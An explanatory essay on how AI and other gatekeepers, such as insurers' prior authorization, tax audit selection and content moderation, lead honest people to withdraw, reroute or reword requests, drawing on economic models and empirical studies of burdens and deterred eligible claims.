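# How AI gatekeepers change the behaviour of honest people

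## What AI gatekeepers do and who counts as honest

An AI gatekeeper is a system that screens requests, claims, tax returns or posts and decides, or helps a person decide, which go through. Health insurers use them to screen the treatments doctors order, tax authorities to screen returns, and social media companies to screen what users write. The stated purpose is usually to stop waste, fraud or abuse and let everything else through. Gatekeepers are much older than AI, and a fixed scoring formula or a nurse with a checklist can do the same job. People learn that a gatekeeper of any kind is there and adjust to it, including those who don't intend to cheat.

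*Barriers and promoters to adapting research findings to clinical care* (Langmack, Ravyn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 American clinicians about hereditary angioedema, a rare inherited illness that causes unpredictable swelling. An attack in the throat can suffocate the patient. Newer drugs prevent attacks, but insurers want to approve them before paying. The clinicians said that hourly employees prepare the paperwork and that the insurers' reviewers they talk to often come from another specialty. After a run of difficult approvals, one doctor had begun limiting prescriptions to "what I think we can simply get."

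Suppose one of this doctor's patients meets every condition in the insurer's written rule for a newer drug. The interviews do not show whether any patient actually did. The doctor expects forms and an argument with the reviewer, so prescribes an older drug without requesting the newer one. The insurer therefore has no record of a denial or an appeal, and a regulator who searched its files for patients wrongly turned away would not find this one.

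An *eligible request* is one that meets the gatekeeper's written rule, even if nobody makes it. A *false refusal* happens when a gatekeeper turns down an eligible request, and it leaves a record that someone can count later. The angioedema patient's case was instead one of *withdrawal*, meaning that the doctor did not make a request that he or she would have made without the gatekeeper.

### How the three kinds of review work

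AI can do four jobs in a review. It can score each item, for instance by estimating how likely a post is to break a rule. It can sort items into queues, so that some get a close look and others get none. It can recommend an outcome to a human reviewer, or it can decide the outcome with no human involved. One model may do several of these jobs. For example, a model that scores items also decides outcomes once the operator sets a threshold above which the system acts automatically.

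**Prior authorization** is a requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before paying for it. The doctor's office sends in the order with the diagnosis and supporting records, and the insurer compares them with its coverage rule. The insurer can approve the request, ask for more documents or deny it, and the patient or the doctor can appeal a denial. The outcome often falls between approval and denial. The Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989) gives the example of a woman due to have her gallbladder out. The reviewer agreed that she needed a hospital bed but questioned the plan to admit her two days early, and the surgeon agreed to admit her on the day of the operation instead. Even after an approval, the insurer may refuse to pay if it later finds serious flaws in the information behind it.

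*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes this advance check from concurrent review, which takes place during care, and retrospective review, which takes place afterwards. Insurers have long automated parts of these reviews with decision trees that generate approvals. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) describe newer tools that go further by checking whether a patient meets the insurer's conditions, drafting a recommendation and the correspondence, and summarising the file for a medical reviewer. They think requests that clearly qualify for approval are well suited to full automation, since insurers approve most requests anyway. In a 2024 survey they cite, 37% of large American health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization.

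Several American states now forbid insurers to let AI alone deny care. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, nearly all of these laws let insurers use AI to flag, recommend and pre-screen, and limit its use only when a decision denies care. Similarly, in the WISeR pilot run by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, AI helps review selected services but licensed clinicians make the denials. It is uncertain how much the human reviewer adds. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary gives the reviewer a fixed idea of the right answer, in which case the AI's recommendation works much like a decision.

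**A tax audit** happens after the taxpayer has worked out the tax and filed a return. The tax authority picks a small share of returns and asks those taxpayers to back up what they reported. The auditor may accept the return or change the tax due, sometimes with a penalty. Computers have long scored returns for audit. *Tax Administration*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a formula called the discriminant function. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses it to score individual returns by "audit potential", the likelihood that an audit will find errors and lead to a change in the tax. Because the score reflects likely errors, whether or not they are deliberate, a careless but truthful return can score high.

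The IRS now also uses AI to help choose returns for audit, as GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The AI scores and sorts returns, and people still do the auditing. The news site FedScoop reported one official's warning that the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit them. Welfare agencies run comparable checks on both new applicants and people already receiving benefits.

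**Automated content moderation** can take place before or after a post appears. A platform may compare an upload with a library of forbidden images before anyone else sees it. More often the post appears at once, and a classifier (a model trained on posts that human moderators have judged) scores how likely it is to break the rules. Depending on the score and on complaints from other users, the platform leaves the post up, shows it to fewer people, sends it to a moderator or removes it. AI often decides alone because no staff could read everything that users write. Chatbots apply the same kind of screening to questions. A filter may stop a question before the chatbot answers it, or the chatbot may decline to answer.

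The timing of a check matters to honest people. An advance check burdens everyone who asks, including those with a perfect case. A later check leaves most people alone, but they all live with some risk of it, and anyone who is checked has already spent the refund or published the post.

### Honest, eligible and worthwhile

It is easy to slide from "honest" to "justified", and a good deal of muddle about gatekeepers comes from that slide.

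An *honest* request does not deceive the gatekeeper, and an honest actor is someone who submits honest requests, or would if they submitted any. This test concerns only what the person tells the gatekeeper, so people who are mistaken, wasteful or rude can pass it. An *eligible* request meets the written rule. A *worthwhile* request does more good than harm, counting everyone it affects. A request can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

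A doctor may order a scan, fill in the form truthfully and satisfy the insurer's rule even though no possible result would change the treatment. The request is honest and eligible, but it wastes money. Because such orders are common, almost nobody argues that insurers should approve everything automatically, as *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), AcademyHealth's guide to the evidence for policymakers, points out.

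A patient can also fail an insurer's rule however much the drug would help. Some of the clinicians whom Langmack and colleagues interviewed had dealt with insurers that would not authorise a drug unless the patient had already tried it, when the clinic had no samples to give. Even care that a reviewer rightly calls unnecessary may be worth something to the patient. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of an extra day in hospital for an overburdened mother.

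Dishonest requests are not always wasteful either. A doctor might falsely claim that a patient tried an older drug without success, so that the insurer will pay for a newer one. The doctor is not an honest actor, but the patient may still need the newer drug.

The three properties carry over to tax and speech with some adjustment. A taxpayer who misreads the law and claims a deduction in good faith is honest but ineligible. Whether the deduction is "worthwhile" mostly doesn't matter, since it moves money between the taxpayer and the state, and what matters is whether the return is correct. Most users who write posts are honest in this narrow sense, because they submit exactly what they want to publish and don't try to fool the filter. A spiteful remark under the writer's own name counts as honest, and the platform's rules may well allow it.

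A doctor can honestly order useless care, so a fall in honest activity is not by itself a harm. If a new review requirement leads doctors to drop pointless scans, their patients lose nothing and whoever pays the premiums gains. If it leads them to drop a drug that prevents throat swelling, a patient may suffocate. The insurer's accounts show fewer orders in both cases. AcademyHealth points out that both sides of the American debate fail to check whether the care was useful. An insurer that books all the care it deterred as savings assumes that the care was unnecessary, and a physicians' group that counts a denial as an injury assumes that the treatment would have helped.

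Written rules are often vague, and then only a ruling can settle whether a request is eligible. If nobody applies, the question stays open. *Translating restrictive law into practice*, a field study of health care for asylum seekers in Germany, describes a case that did not involve AI. German law restricts what care asylum seekers can have, and doctors must sometimes apply to the authorities to cover the cost. A 28-year-old man who could not fully move his elbow after an injury brought a general practitioner a prescription for physiotherapy from an orthopaedic clinic. The practitioner told him that it "is not paid" and that he should exercise with light weights on his own. The practitioner evidently filed no application, so it is unknown whether the authorities would have covered the physiotherapy.

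At one facility in the same study, two doctors reviewed their colleagues' referrals every week and decided which applications to forward, to raise the facility's success rate. They acted as gatekeepers themselves, screening applications before the authorities saw them. An outsider can infer very little about how generous the authorities are from a high success rate achieved this way.

### Deterrence, the sentinel effect and the chilling effect

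Researchers in different fields have their own names for what checks do to behaviour, and the names overlap.

*General deterrence* is the effect of possible checks on everyone who might face one. For example, a waiter may report his tips because the tax authority could audit him, even if it never does. *Specific deterrence* is the effect of a check on the later behaviour of the person checked. Whether a check makes that person more careful, as the term implies, has to be tested, because an audit could also teach a taxpayer what auditors fail to notice.

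The *sentinel effect* is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone will review one's decisions, rather than from a refusal. Examples are a doctor who thinks harder about a scan because a reviewer will read the order, and the angioedema doctor who writes a different prescription. General deterrence also affects people whom nobody has refused or punished, but the two usually differ in how certain the review is. Every order for a drug on the insurer's list goes to review, whereas a taxpayer faces only a chance of an audit and a possible penalty. Either term fits when a platform scans every post but acts on few.

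A *chilling effect* is the deterrence of lawful or permitted conduct, especially speech. The term is defined by the kind of conduct people give up, whatever made them give it up. A taxpayer who leaves out a valid deduction because she fears an audit shows both general deterrence and a chilling effect. If she leaves it out because last year's audit was miserable, the deterrence is specific, but it is still a chilling effect. The waiter who is deterred from hiding his tips shows no chilling effect, because hiding income was never permitted.

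"Chilling" should be a neutral term here, although it sounds negative. A doctor who decides against an eligible but pointless scan meets the definition because she has given up permitted conduct, yet nobody is worse off.

### Four responses

Honest people respond to gatekeepers in at least four ways: they withdraw, reroute, reword, or behave differently after a check. *Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior* (Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu, 2025) uses a survey of American prescribers with questions close to several of these responses. The questions covered how often prescribers avoided newer medications because they expected trouble with prior authorization, even for patients they believed met evidence-based guidelines. They also covered how often delays had led prescribers to prescribe something other than they had planned, and how often they had modified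 a diagnosis to obtain approval.

Withdrawing means not making the request at all. For example, the doctor does not order the drug, the taxpayer does not claim the deduction, or the user deletes the draft.

Rerouting means getting something another way. A doctor may prescribe an alternative that needs no approval, and a patient who can afford it may pay in cash. Someone with a question that a chatbot might decline can use a search engine instead. The substitute may be as good as the original, or cheaper, or worse.

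Rewording means asking for the same thing in other terms. Much of it is harmless or even useful, as when a doctor adds the test result that the insurer's rule mentions. Changing a diagnosis is harder to classify. A doctor who picks the diagnosis the insurer covers when two fit the patient has arguably deceived nobody, but one who writes down a false diagnosis no longer counts as honest. Those making requests now use AI too. Mello and colleagues describe hospitals and clinics using it to gather records and write the explanation of why a treatment is necessary.

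"Behaving differently after a check" refers to whatever a person does after a review, whether or not it found anything wrong, such as filing the next year's tax return after an audit or writing the next post after a removal. Someone who has been checked knows things about the gatekeeper that others can only guess, such as how long a review takes and whether the reviewer listens.

One decision can combine several of these. The doctor who gives up on the newer angioedema drug and prescribes an older one has withdrawn one request and rerouted to another. If the older drug also needs approval, the insurer's files will show an ordinary, approved request. A model trained on those files learns from people who have already adjusted to the gatekeeper, a problem computer scientists study as performative prediction.

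## Why an honest person may decide not to ask

A person with an eligible request has to decide whether making it is worth the trouble. Let *B* be the benefit of approval, *C* the cost of applying, and *L* the further loss if the gatekeeper refuses the request or accuses the applicant of something. Let *f* be the chance of a false refusal, as the applicant sees it. The applicant pays *C* either way, gains *B* with probability 1 − *f* and loses *L* with probability *f*, so applying pays when

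(1 − *f*)*B* − *fL* − *C* > 0.

Rearranging gives the highest risk of refusal that the applicant will accept: *f* must be below (*B* − *C*)/(*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 100, *L* = 50 and *C* = 20, the limit is 80/150, or about 0.53, so this person would apply even if they expected a false refusal half the time. If longer forms raise *C* to 60, the limit falls to about 0.27. If *C* stays at 20 but *L* rises to 300, perhaps because a refusal now brings a fraud investigation, the limit falls to 0.20. Either change would deter an applicant who expects a false refusal one time in three, even though the written rule and the share of eligible requests that the gatekeeper refuses stay the same.

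*C* covers more than filling in forms. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides the burdens of public programmes into learning costs (finding out that a benefit exists and what it requires), compliance costs (time and paperwork) and psychological costs (how dealing with the state makes people feel). *B* is the gain over the next best option, so it shrinks when an easy substitute exists. If an older drug that needs no approval would bring 70 of the 100, *B* is only 30, and with *L* = 50 and *C* = 20 the limit drops to 0.125.

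In prior authorization, the doctor's office does the paperwork, but the patient gets most of the benefit. A doctor who weighs the office's time heavily may give up on a request that the patient would gladly have pursued.

Because *f* is a belief, it can be wrong. News stories about computers denying claims can raise it while the true rate of false refusals stays the same. An insurer that halves its false refusals may see no new requests if doctors don't hear about the change.

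### When the cheat stays and the honest person leaves

A gatekeeper can catch cheats more often than it refuses honest people and still end up with a worse mix of applicants. A cheat with *B* = 300, *L* = 300, *C* = 20 and a 40% chance of getting caught expects 180 − 120 − 20 = +40 from applying, and so applies. An honest person with *B* = 100, the same *L* and *C*, and a 25% chance of being refused (*f* = 0.25) expects 75 − 75 − 20 = −20, and so doesn't apply.

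The cheat has more to gain and so accepts more risk, up to a limit of 280/600, or about 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the honest person. The bad outcome, in which the honest person leaves and the cheat stays, occurs whenever the honest person's risk of refusal is above their limit and the cheat's risk of detection is below theirs. If both had the same benefit, loss and cost, they would share one limit, and this outcome could occur only if the gatekeeper refused honest people more often than cheats.

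Judging either person more accurately improves the outcome in the example. If the honest person's *f* falls to 0.15, applying is worth +20 to them. If the cheat's chance of getting caught rises to 50%, applying is worth −20 to the cheat. Heavier penalties work less well. Raising *L* to 500 for both deters the cheat, for whom applying is then worth −40, but it discourages the honest person even more, at −70. Lowering the penalty for people whose requests fail for innocent reasons helps far more. With *L* = 50 for the honest person alone, applying is worth +42.5 to them.

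Under the formula, cheats can have less to gain than honest people. Someone padding a small claim has a small *B* and may be the first to give up, while a patient who could suffocate without a drug has a very large *B* and will put up with a lot. The honest people most likely to withdraw are those with moderate stakes, or those who would lose a lot from an accusation.

### Burdens as a screening device

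Some economists think a burden on applicants can be useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered a government that wants to help the needy but cannot tell who they are. They argued that it should sometimes make benefits unpleasant to claim, and they used the word *ordeals* for burdens that do no direct good to anyone. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. If a tedious procedure takes 11 units from each applicant, the first person would end up 89 ahead and the second 1 behind, so only the first applies. The procedure wastes the first applicant's time, but the government avoids a payment that would have done little good and can pay more to people who need it.

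An ordeal raises *C*. It selects well when the people it should keep have a larger *B*, or find the burden lighter, than the people it should deter. It doesn't solve the problem in the example of the cheat. If *C* rises from 20 to 50, the cheat still expects +10, and the honest person has even less reason to apply.

Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a girl with viral encephalitis, a brain infection. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, would pay for her care only if she stayed in hospital, but she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the waiver, but thought the requirement might still make sense on average, because most very sick patients would want to be in hospital anyway. They also conceded that any workable restrictions will deny benefits to some of the people who are meant to receive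 them.

In *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser later applied the argument to health care, where the most common ordeal is waiting. The argument relies on the assumption that patients who value care more are more willing to wait for it. But willingness also depends on a patient's finances. A patient who would lose a day's pay by waiting may decide not to wait, even if they need the care more than a retired patient who would lose nothing.

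*Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar problem in school admissions. In its model, a student's score is skill multiplied by effort, and some students have less time for effort than others. Suppose one student has skill 2 but can manage only 0.3 units of effort, for a top score of 0.6, while another has skill 1 and can manage 0.9 units. A school that admits everyone scoring at least 0.7 gets only the less skilled student. The paper shows that a lottery can do better. If a score of 0.6 brings a 50% chance of admission, and a place is worth 1 unit of effort to each student, the more skilled student still finds 0.3 units worthwhile, but the other would need 0.6 and gives up. However, the school then turns the more skilled student away half the time. A risk of refusal can therefore sometimes select better than a high required score, provided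 that the wrong applicants need more effort to qualify.

Deshpande and Li show in *Who Is Screened Out?* that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model can also predict worse selection, if the burden is mental rather than a matter of time. Highly paid people lose more from an hour in a queue, but a confusing form is harder for people with less education, who are often the ones a programme is meant to help.

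Deshpande and Li then tested this on American disability benefits. They studied the closing of 118 local Social Security offices, which helped people apply but did not decide who was medically eligible, by comparing areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% after a closing, but the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16%. That was 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals per postal area each quarter. If the missing approvals all belonged to people who no longer applied, nearly four in five of the deterred applicants would have succeeded, compared with about half of applicants before the closings. Some of the missing approvals may instead belong to people who applied without help and made a weaker case, but in both cases eligible people went without benefits because of the closings.

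The added burdens look small. The average wait at neighbouring offices grew by 4.8 minutes, and the drive to the nearest open office by about 10. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the drop in applications to crowding at those offices, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low past earnings. They estimate that, under the government's own standard of disability, the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved. If only the most severely disabled deserve benefits, however, the closings did more good than harm.

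The whole debate depends on who is deserving. Lecture slides from MIT describe two views of eligible people who do not claim. On one view, lawmakers decided who should get the money when they wrote the eligibility rules, so ideally everyone eligible would claim it. On the other, the budget is limited, so a burden does good if it steers the money to the neediest eligible people.

Other experiments give the ordeal argument some support. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied people who were probably eligible for SNAP, the American food benefit, but had not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who also received help with applying. The people who enrolled because of the information or help were less sick and qualified for smaller benefits than the average enrollee in the group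 left alone, so the usual burdens had been keeping out people with somewhat less need. But needier people may also be less able to judge whether applying is worthwhile, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo consider their results consistent with that.

In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues compared automatic enrolment in a welfare programme with requiring households to apply in person. The requirement disproportionately screened out richer households, but adding to the burden was less useful. Their paper, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, reports that a longer distance to the application site deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions, and that waits would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to produce any further detectable selection.

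None of these programmes used AI. The nearest case is Indiana's automation of its welfare offices, which Wu and Meyer studied in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, using the records of nearly 3 million recipients. A year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. The new system screened out less needy people when they first applied, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict, but needier people when they had to prove their eligibility again.

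Kleinman (2026) calls the conflict between these findings unresolved. The findings probably differ partly because the programmes imposed different kinds of burden. Applying in person takes up a well-off household's valuable time for a benefit it barely needs, whereas losing help with a complicated application hurts people who struggle with forms. A gatekeeper that requires detailed records and a well-argued explanation is more like the disability programme than the Indonesian one.

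### Vague rules and over-compliance

People can often choose how much to ask for as well as whether to ask, and a vague rule can lead them to ask for less than it allows. Richard Craswell and John Calfee explained why in a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

Their model concerns someone who benefits from an activity that may harm others, such as a railway whose sparks can set fields alight. If the railway knows exactly how much care the courts require, it takes that much. If it doesn't know, it is tempted to take too little, because the courts may let it off even if it is careless. But it also has a reason to take too much, because each extra precaution lowers the chance of having to pay for the damage at all.

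A made-up tax case shows the same tension. A taxpayer has real expenses that would save her $120 in tax, but the law allows only "reasonable" expenses. The tax authority checks every return, and she thinks the auditor's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120 in savings. Going over it, even slightly, costs her $60. Each dollar of savings she claims above $80 adds 2.5 percentage points to her chance of going over, which raises her expected cost by $1.50, more than the $1 it saves. She therefore stops at $80, although the limit is $100 on average. If going over cost only $30, each extra dollar would add just 75 cents to her expected cost, and she would claim the full $120.

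Calfee and Craswell show that an auditor's errors need not cancel out, even if the auditor is as likely to be generous as strict, as in this example. A vaguer limit does not always make people more cautious. If the taxpayer thought the limit could be anywhere from $40 to $160, each extra dollar she claimed would add only 50 cents to the expected cost of the $60 charge, so she would claim everything.

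Much of the over-compliance comes from large penalties for slight breaches. In Calfee and Craswell's model, people never over-comply when the penalty starts at zero and rises with the extra harm, and they may do too little. When a slight breach brings a large penalty, people who dislike risk are more likely to over-comply. If a platform suspends an account over one post that slightly breaks an unclear rule, users have a strong reason to avoid posting anything close to breaking it.

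The effect of an unclear rule also depends on how it is enforced. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises a model in which uncertainty harms firms when worse violations are more likely to bring enforcement. Uncertainty can do less harm when requests are checked in advance. If a precise rule would exclude a patient's treatment, a vague one leaves some hope of approval, and asking may take little more than paperwork.

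Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, argues that this kind of uncertainty can benefit society. European competition law exempts certain agreements between firms whose market shares are below 30%, but firms can't predict exactly how the authorities will measure their shares. A firm with a 25% share risks a penalty, so it drops the agreement if it has little to gain, while a firm with a 35% share might escape one, so it goes ahead if it has a lot to gain. Lang finds that society benefits even though some lawful firms drop out and some violators go ahead, much as in the example of the honest person and the cheat.

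Lang's result depends on counting the violator's gain as a gain to society, and on an authority that sets its threshold well but cannot see how much each firm would gain. A firm that saves costs through a technically forbidden agreement may create value, but someone who cheats an insurer mostly takes money from other people, so the argument hardly applies to fraud.

### A classifier that shapes who applies

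*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies the decision to apply as a machine learning problem. In most earlier research on how people respond to classifiers, people can change their features, the information the classifier uses. In this paper, they can only decide whether to take part.

In the model, a firm trains a classifier on past data and uses it to screen job applicants. Those who pass take a perfectly accurate test, such as a trial period, and the firm hires those who prove qualified. A job is worth 1 to a candidate, and the test costs the candidate *c*, a number between 0 and 1. Candidates don't know whether they will pass the screen or whether they are qualified. They know only the classifier's *precision*, the share of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. The firm publishes this figure for each group of candidates,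 such as people in the same occupation.

A candidate whom the classifier rejects pays nothing. The expected value of applying is therefore

(chance of passing the screen) × (precision − *c*).

Candidates apply when their group's precision, the share of those passing who are qualified, is at least the test's cost, *c*. Their chance of passing doesn't affect the decision as long as it is above zero. If 7 in 10 of those who pass from a group are qualified, everyone in the group applies when the test costs 0.65 and no one does when it costs 0.75. Qualified members also stay away in the second case because they cannot tell that they are qualified. In the earlier formula, by contrast, applicants pay *C* up front and may suffer a further loss if the gatekeeper refuses them.

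The classifier therefore affects who applies, even if the firm didn't intend it to. Engineers usually train for accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, while candidates use precision to decide whether to apply. Horowitz and colleagues prove that very low accuracy for a group keeps its members from applying and that high enough accuracy ensures they apply. Between these extremes, a group's members may apply under one classifier but not under another that is equally accurate for them.

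A firm that understands this can use it to keep whole groups from applying. Suppose that in every group the share of qualified people is below *c*, and that the classifier can set a separate bar for each group. Then the classifier that is most accurate on the people who apply leaves only one group applying, the one whose members the firm can classify most accurately. The firm can keep the other groups away by setting bars they have no hope of passing.

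Horowitz and colleagues consider statistical parity, a fairness rule that requires the classifier to pass the same share of every group. The rule stops the firm from picking groups at will, but groups then apply in order of how many qualified members they have, starting with those that have the most. A qualified person from a group with few is therefore among the last to find applying worthwhile. A subsidy that lowers the test's cost for that group can move it up the order.

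The experiments used two public datasets, one grouped by race and the other by job, and a computer simulated the decisions to apply. On the first, with *c* = 0.7, an ordinary classifier was 85.2% accurate on those who applied, and on average 3 of the 4 groups applied. A classifier trained to anticipate the candidates' decisions reached 91.1%, but barely more than one group applied. On the second dataset, with *c* = 0.8, nobody applied under the ordinary classifier. The firm gained accuracy, but qualified people lost out by staying away, and statistical parity did not fix that.

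The mathematics shows that this behaviour is possible, but the simulations cannot show how common it is among real people. The candidates in the model are rational, believe the published figures and know nothing else about their own chances. Real applicants often have only rumours about a gatekeeper, and some know that they qualify. The model also suits markets with many good candidates and few places, where a firm loses little by missing some of them. A health insurer that promises to cover needed care cannot excuse missing patients who need it. If it judged its classifier only by accuracy on the requests it received, it could improve that accuracy by discouraging the patients whose cases were hardest to classify. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a classifier can also look fair because the groups that would have made fairness difficult never apply.

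## Requests that are never made: prior authorization and medical audits

When an insurer begins to require approval for a procedure, doctors usually perform it less often. Part of the fall comes from refusals, and part from requests that doctors no longer make. Suppose that doctors would perform 1,000 procedures a year without the requirement. With it, they request 900, the insurer refuses 100, and they perform 800. Of the 200 missing procedures, 100 come from withdrawal and 100 from refusal. In general,

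fall in use = (expected procedures − requests) + refusals.

Readers can tell little about the size of the fall from the refusal rate alone. In this example the insurer refuses 11% of requests. If doctors had requested only 810 procedures and the insurer had refused 10, the refusal rate would be about 1%, yet patients would still get 800 procedures. The insurer could truthfully advertise that it approves 99% of requests, even though its requirement had cut the number of procedures by a fifth.

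### What the split needs

An insurer has records of requests, refusals and the procedures it paid for, but nobody has a record of how many requests doctors would have made without the authorization requirement. Researchers have to estimate that number from earlier years or from similar patients who face no requirement. Last year's count can mislead them if use would have changed anyway. For example, if doctors performed a procedure 1,000 times last year and requested it 900 times this year, after the requirement began, they seem to have held back 100 requests. But if use would have grown to 1,100 without the requirement, they held back 200, and the insurer's records would be the same in both cases.

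Resubmission makes the split less clear, because one patient can generate several requests. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients the insurer refused try again, and 40 succeed. Doctors then perform 840 procedures, 160 fewer than expected. How many of those 160 count as withdrawals depends on whether one counts patients or requests.

| | Counting patients | Counting forms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 960 |
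| Refusals | 60 (after any second try) | 120 |
| Withdrawals (1,000 minus requests) | 100 | 40 |
| Fall in use | 160 | 160 |

Counting forms understates withdrawal by more than half, so separating withdrawal from refusal correctly requires records that link all the requests for one patient's treatment. Even linked records don't separate the two perfectly, because 40 of the 60 patients who ended with a refusal never tried again.

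If approval takes two weeks, the procedures that doctors would have performed in the last two weeks of a 13-week quarter move into the next one. The first quarter then shows a fall of 2/13, or 15%, even if every patient eventually gets the procedure. The second quarter looks normal because it gains as many late procedures from the first as it loses to the third. Some patients give up during the wait, so their requests are approved but the procedures never happen.

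The split doesn't show how many of the withdrawn requests were eligible. To find out, a researcher has to apply the insurer's written rule to the medical records of patients for whom nobody made a request.

### Drugs that need approval

Refusals can account for only a tiny part of the fall. Kahan, Chinitz and colleagues (2006), in *When gatekeepers meet the sentinel*, studied an Israeli managed care organisation, an insurer that also oversees its members' care. The organisation temporarily required approval for tablets of the antibiotic cefuroxime, and the study compared matching three-month periods before, during and after the requirement.

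Doctors wrote 5,538 prescriptions for the tablets in the first period, 1,036 while the requirement was in force, and 3,961 afterwards. The organisation refused only 8.5% of requests. If the 1,036 prescriptions are the approved ones, doctors made about 1,132 requests and the organisation refused 96. Prescriptions fell by 4,502, so refusals explain about 2% of the fall, and requests that doctors never made explain nearly all the rest. Kahan and colleagues also think a sentinel effect is the likely cause.

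Most of these patients probably got a different antibiotic. Cefuroxime's share of antibiotic prescriptions dropped from 8.0% to 1.2%, and those percentages imply that doctors wrote more antibiotic prescriptions in total in the second period than in the first. The mix of illnesses they treated with cefuroxime also changed, and later moved back towards the old pattern. Doctors may have reserved the drug for certain patients or recorded different diagnoses.

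After the requirement ended, cefuroxime recovered to only 4.3% of antibiotic prescriptions. Perhaps doctors had got used to prescribing something else, so the effect of the review persisted. But the study had no comparison group, and cefuroxime's share might have fallen anyway.

Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues (2023), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, had a much better comparison. They studied Medicare Part D, in which private plans insure older Americans' prescription drugs. If low-income members don't choose a plan, the government often assigns them one at random, and 91% of those in the study stayed in their assigned plan. Plans differ in how they cover the same drug. For example, of nine plans open to these patients in New York in 2009, four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restrictions, two required prior authorization and three did not cover it. Members pay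 almost nothing for covered drugs in any of these plans, so price differences don't distort the comparison.

Using data from 2007 to 2015, the study found that a restriction cut the number of patients taking a drug by 26.8%. This figure covers both ordinary prior authorization and rules that make patients try a cheaper drug first. In a revised version, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) put the fall at 26.9%.

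The 2023 version used a model of how patients choose among drugs of the same class to estimate what the other patients took instead. In the model, restrictions deter 28.9% of the people who would otherwise take a restricted drug. Of those, 46.2% switch to an unrestricted drug in the class and 53.8% take none. So out of 100 patients who would have taken the drug, about 71 still take it, 13 take a substitute and 16 go without.

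A patient can go without a drug even though nobody decided against requesting authorization. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 83% of requests began only after a patient had run into the requirement, for instance at the pharmacy. The patient then has to contact the doctor, who must submit the form or choose another drug. The researchers suspect that some patients never do. Part of the work of applying falls on patients who may not know that there is anything to apply for.

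These averages combine very different cases. When plans restricted a group of new blood thinners, about 23% of the patients who would have used them did not, but essentially all of that 23% took warfarin, a cheap older blood thinner, instead.

The Part D data don't include requests or refusals, so they can't directly show how much of the fall comes from refusals and how much from withdrawal. In the studies that Brot-Goldberg and colleagues collected, refusal rates range from 1.5% to 15%. If 1.5% of requests are refused, the 71 patients who take the drug come from about 72 requests, and the one refusal accounts for only 4% of the fall. If 15% are refused, they come from about 84 requests, and the 13 refusals account for 43% of the fall. None of these rates comes from a setting quite like Part D, but across this range withdrawal accounts for more than half of the fall.

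It is harder to settle whether the missing prescriptions were worth their cost, and the two versions of the paper give different impressions. Both estimate that the restrictions saved $96 per member per year and created about $10 of paperwork. To value the lost drugs, the researchers looked at how people's drug use changed when they joined the subsidy programme and their drugs became nearly free. From that, they inferred what patients would have paid for the drugs they gave up.

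In 2023 the estimated loss to patients was $13 per member per year if restrictions deterred those who valued the drugs least, and $81 if they deterred patients at random. Both are below the net savings of $86. The 2024 estimates were about $56 and $207. On the later figures, the restrictions are worthwhile only if they mainly deter patients who gain little from the drugs. What poor patients would pay for a drug is also a doubtful guide to how much they need it, as Brot and colleagues partly acknowledge.

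The evidence on who loses the drugs is mixed. Restrictions had smaller effects in classes of drugs with large known benefits and on patients who already took the drug, but larger effects on older, sicker and non-white patients.

### Eligible patients who go without

*Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) came closer to counting withdrawn requests that insurers would have approved. It examined drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme in 2017 and 2018. One plan required approval only for children under 6, another only for patients over 18, and another only for those over 21. Patients a few months on either side of these age limits are very similar, so a sudden change in prescriptions there most likely comes from the requirement. Prescriptions did not change suddenly at those ages in plans whose rules stayed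 the same.

On average, the requirement cut the share of patients with any ADHD prescription by 14.7%. Patients who did get their drugs got them 2.4 days later. The share fell by 10.6% at age 18 and by 29.4% at age 21, where nearly every ADHD drug needed approval. At age 6, overall use did not clearly fall, because doctors switched to drugs that did not need approval.

Alpert and Sun also obtained the plans' approval criteria, which insurers normally keep private, and used them to identify patients who probably qualified. They reasoned that a plan would approve these patients once it had the paperwork, so any fall in use among them must come from the hassle of applying. Among patients who didn't qualify, refusals also reduced use. Comparing the two groups, Alpert and Sun conclude that hassle explains more of the total fall than refusals do.

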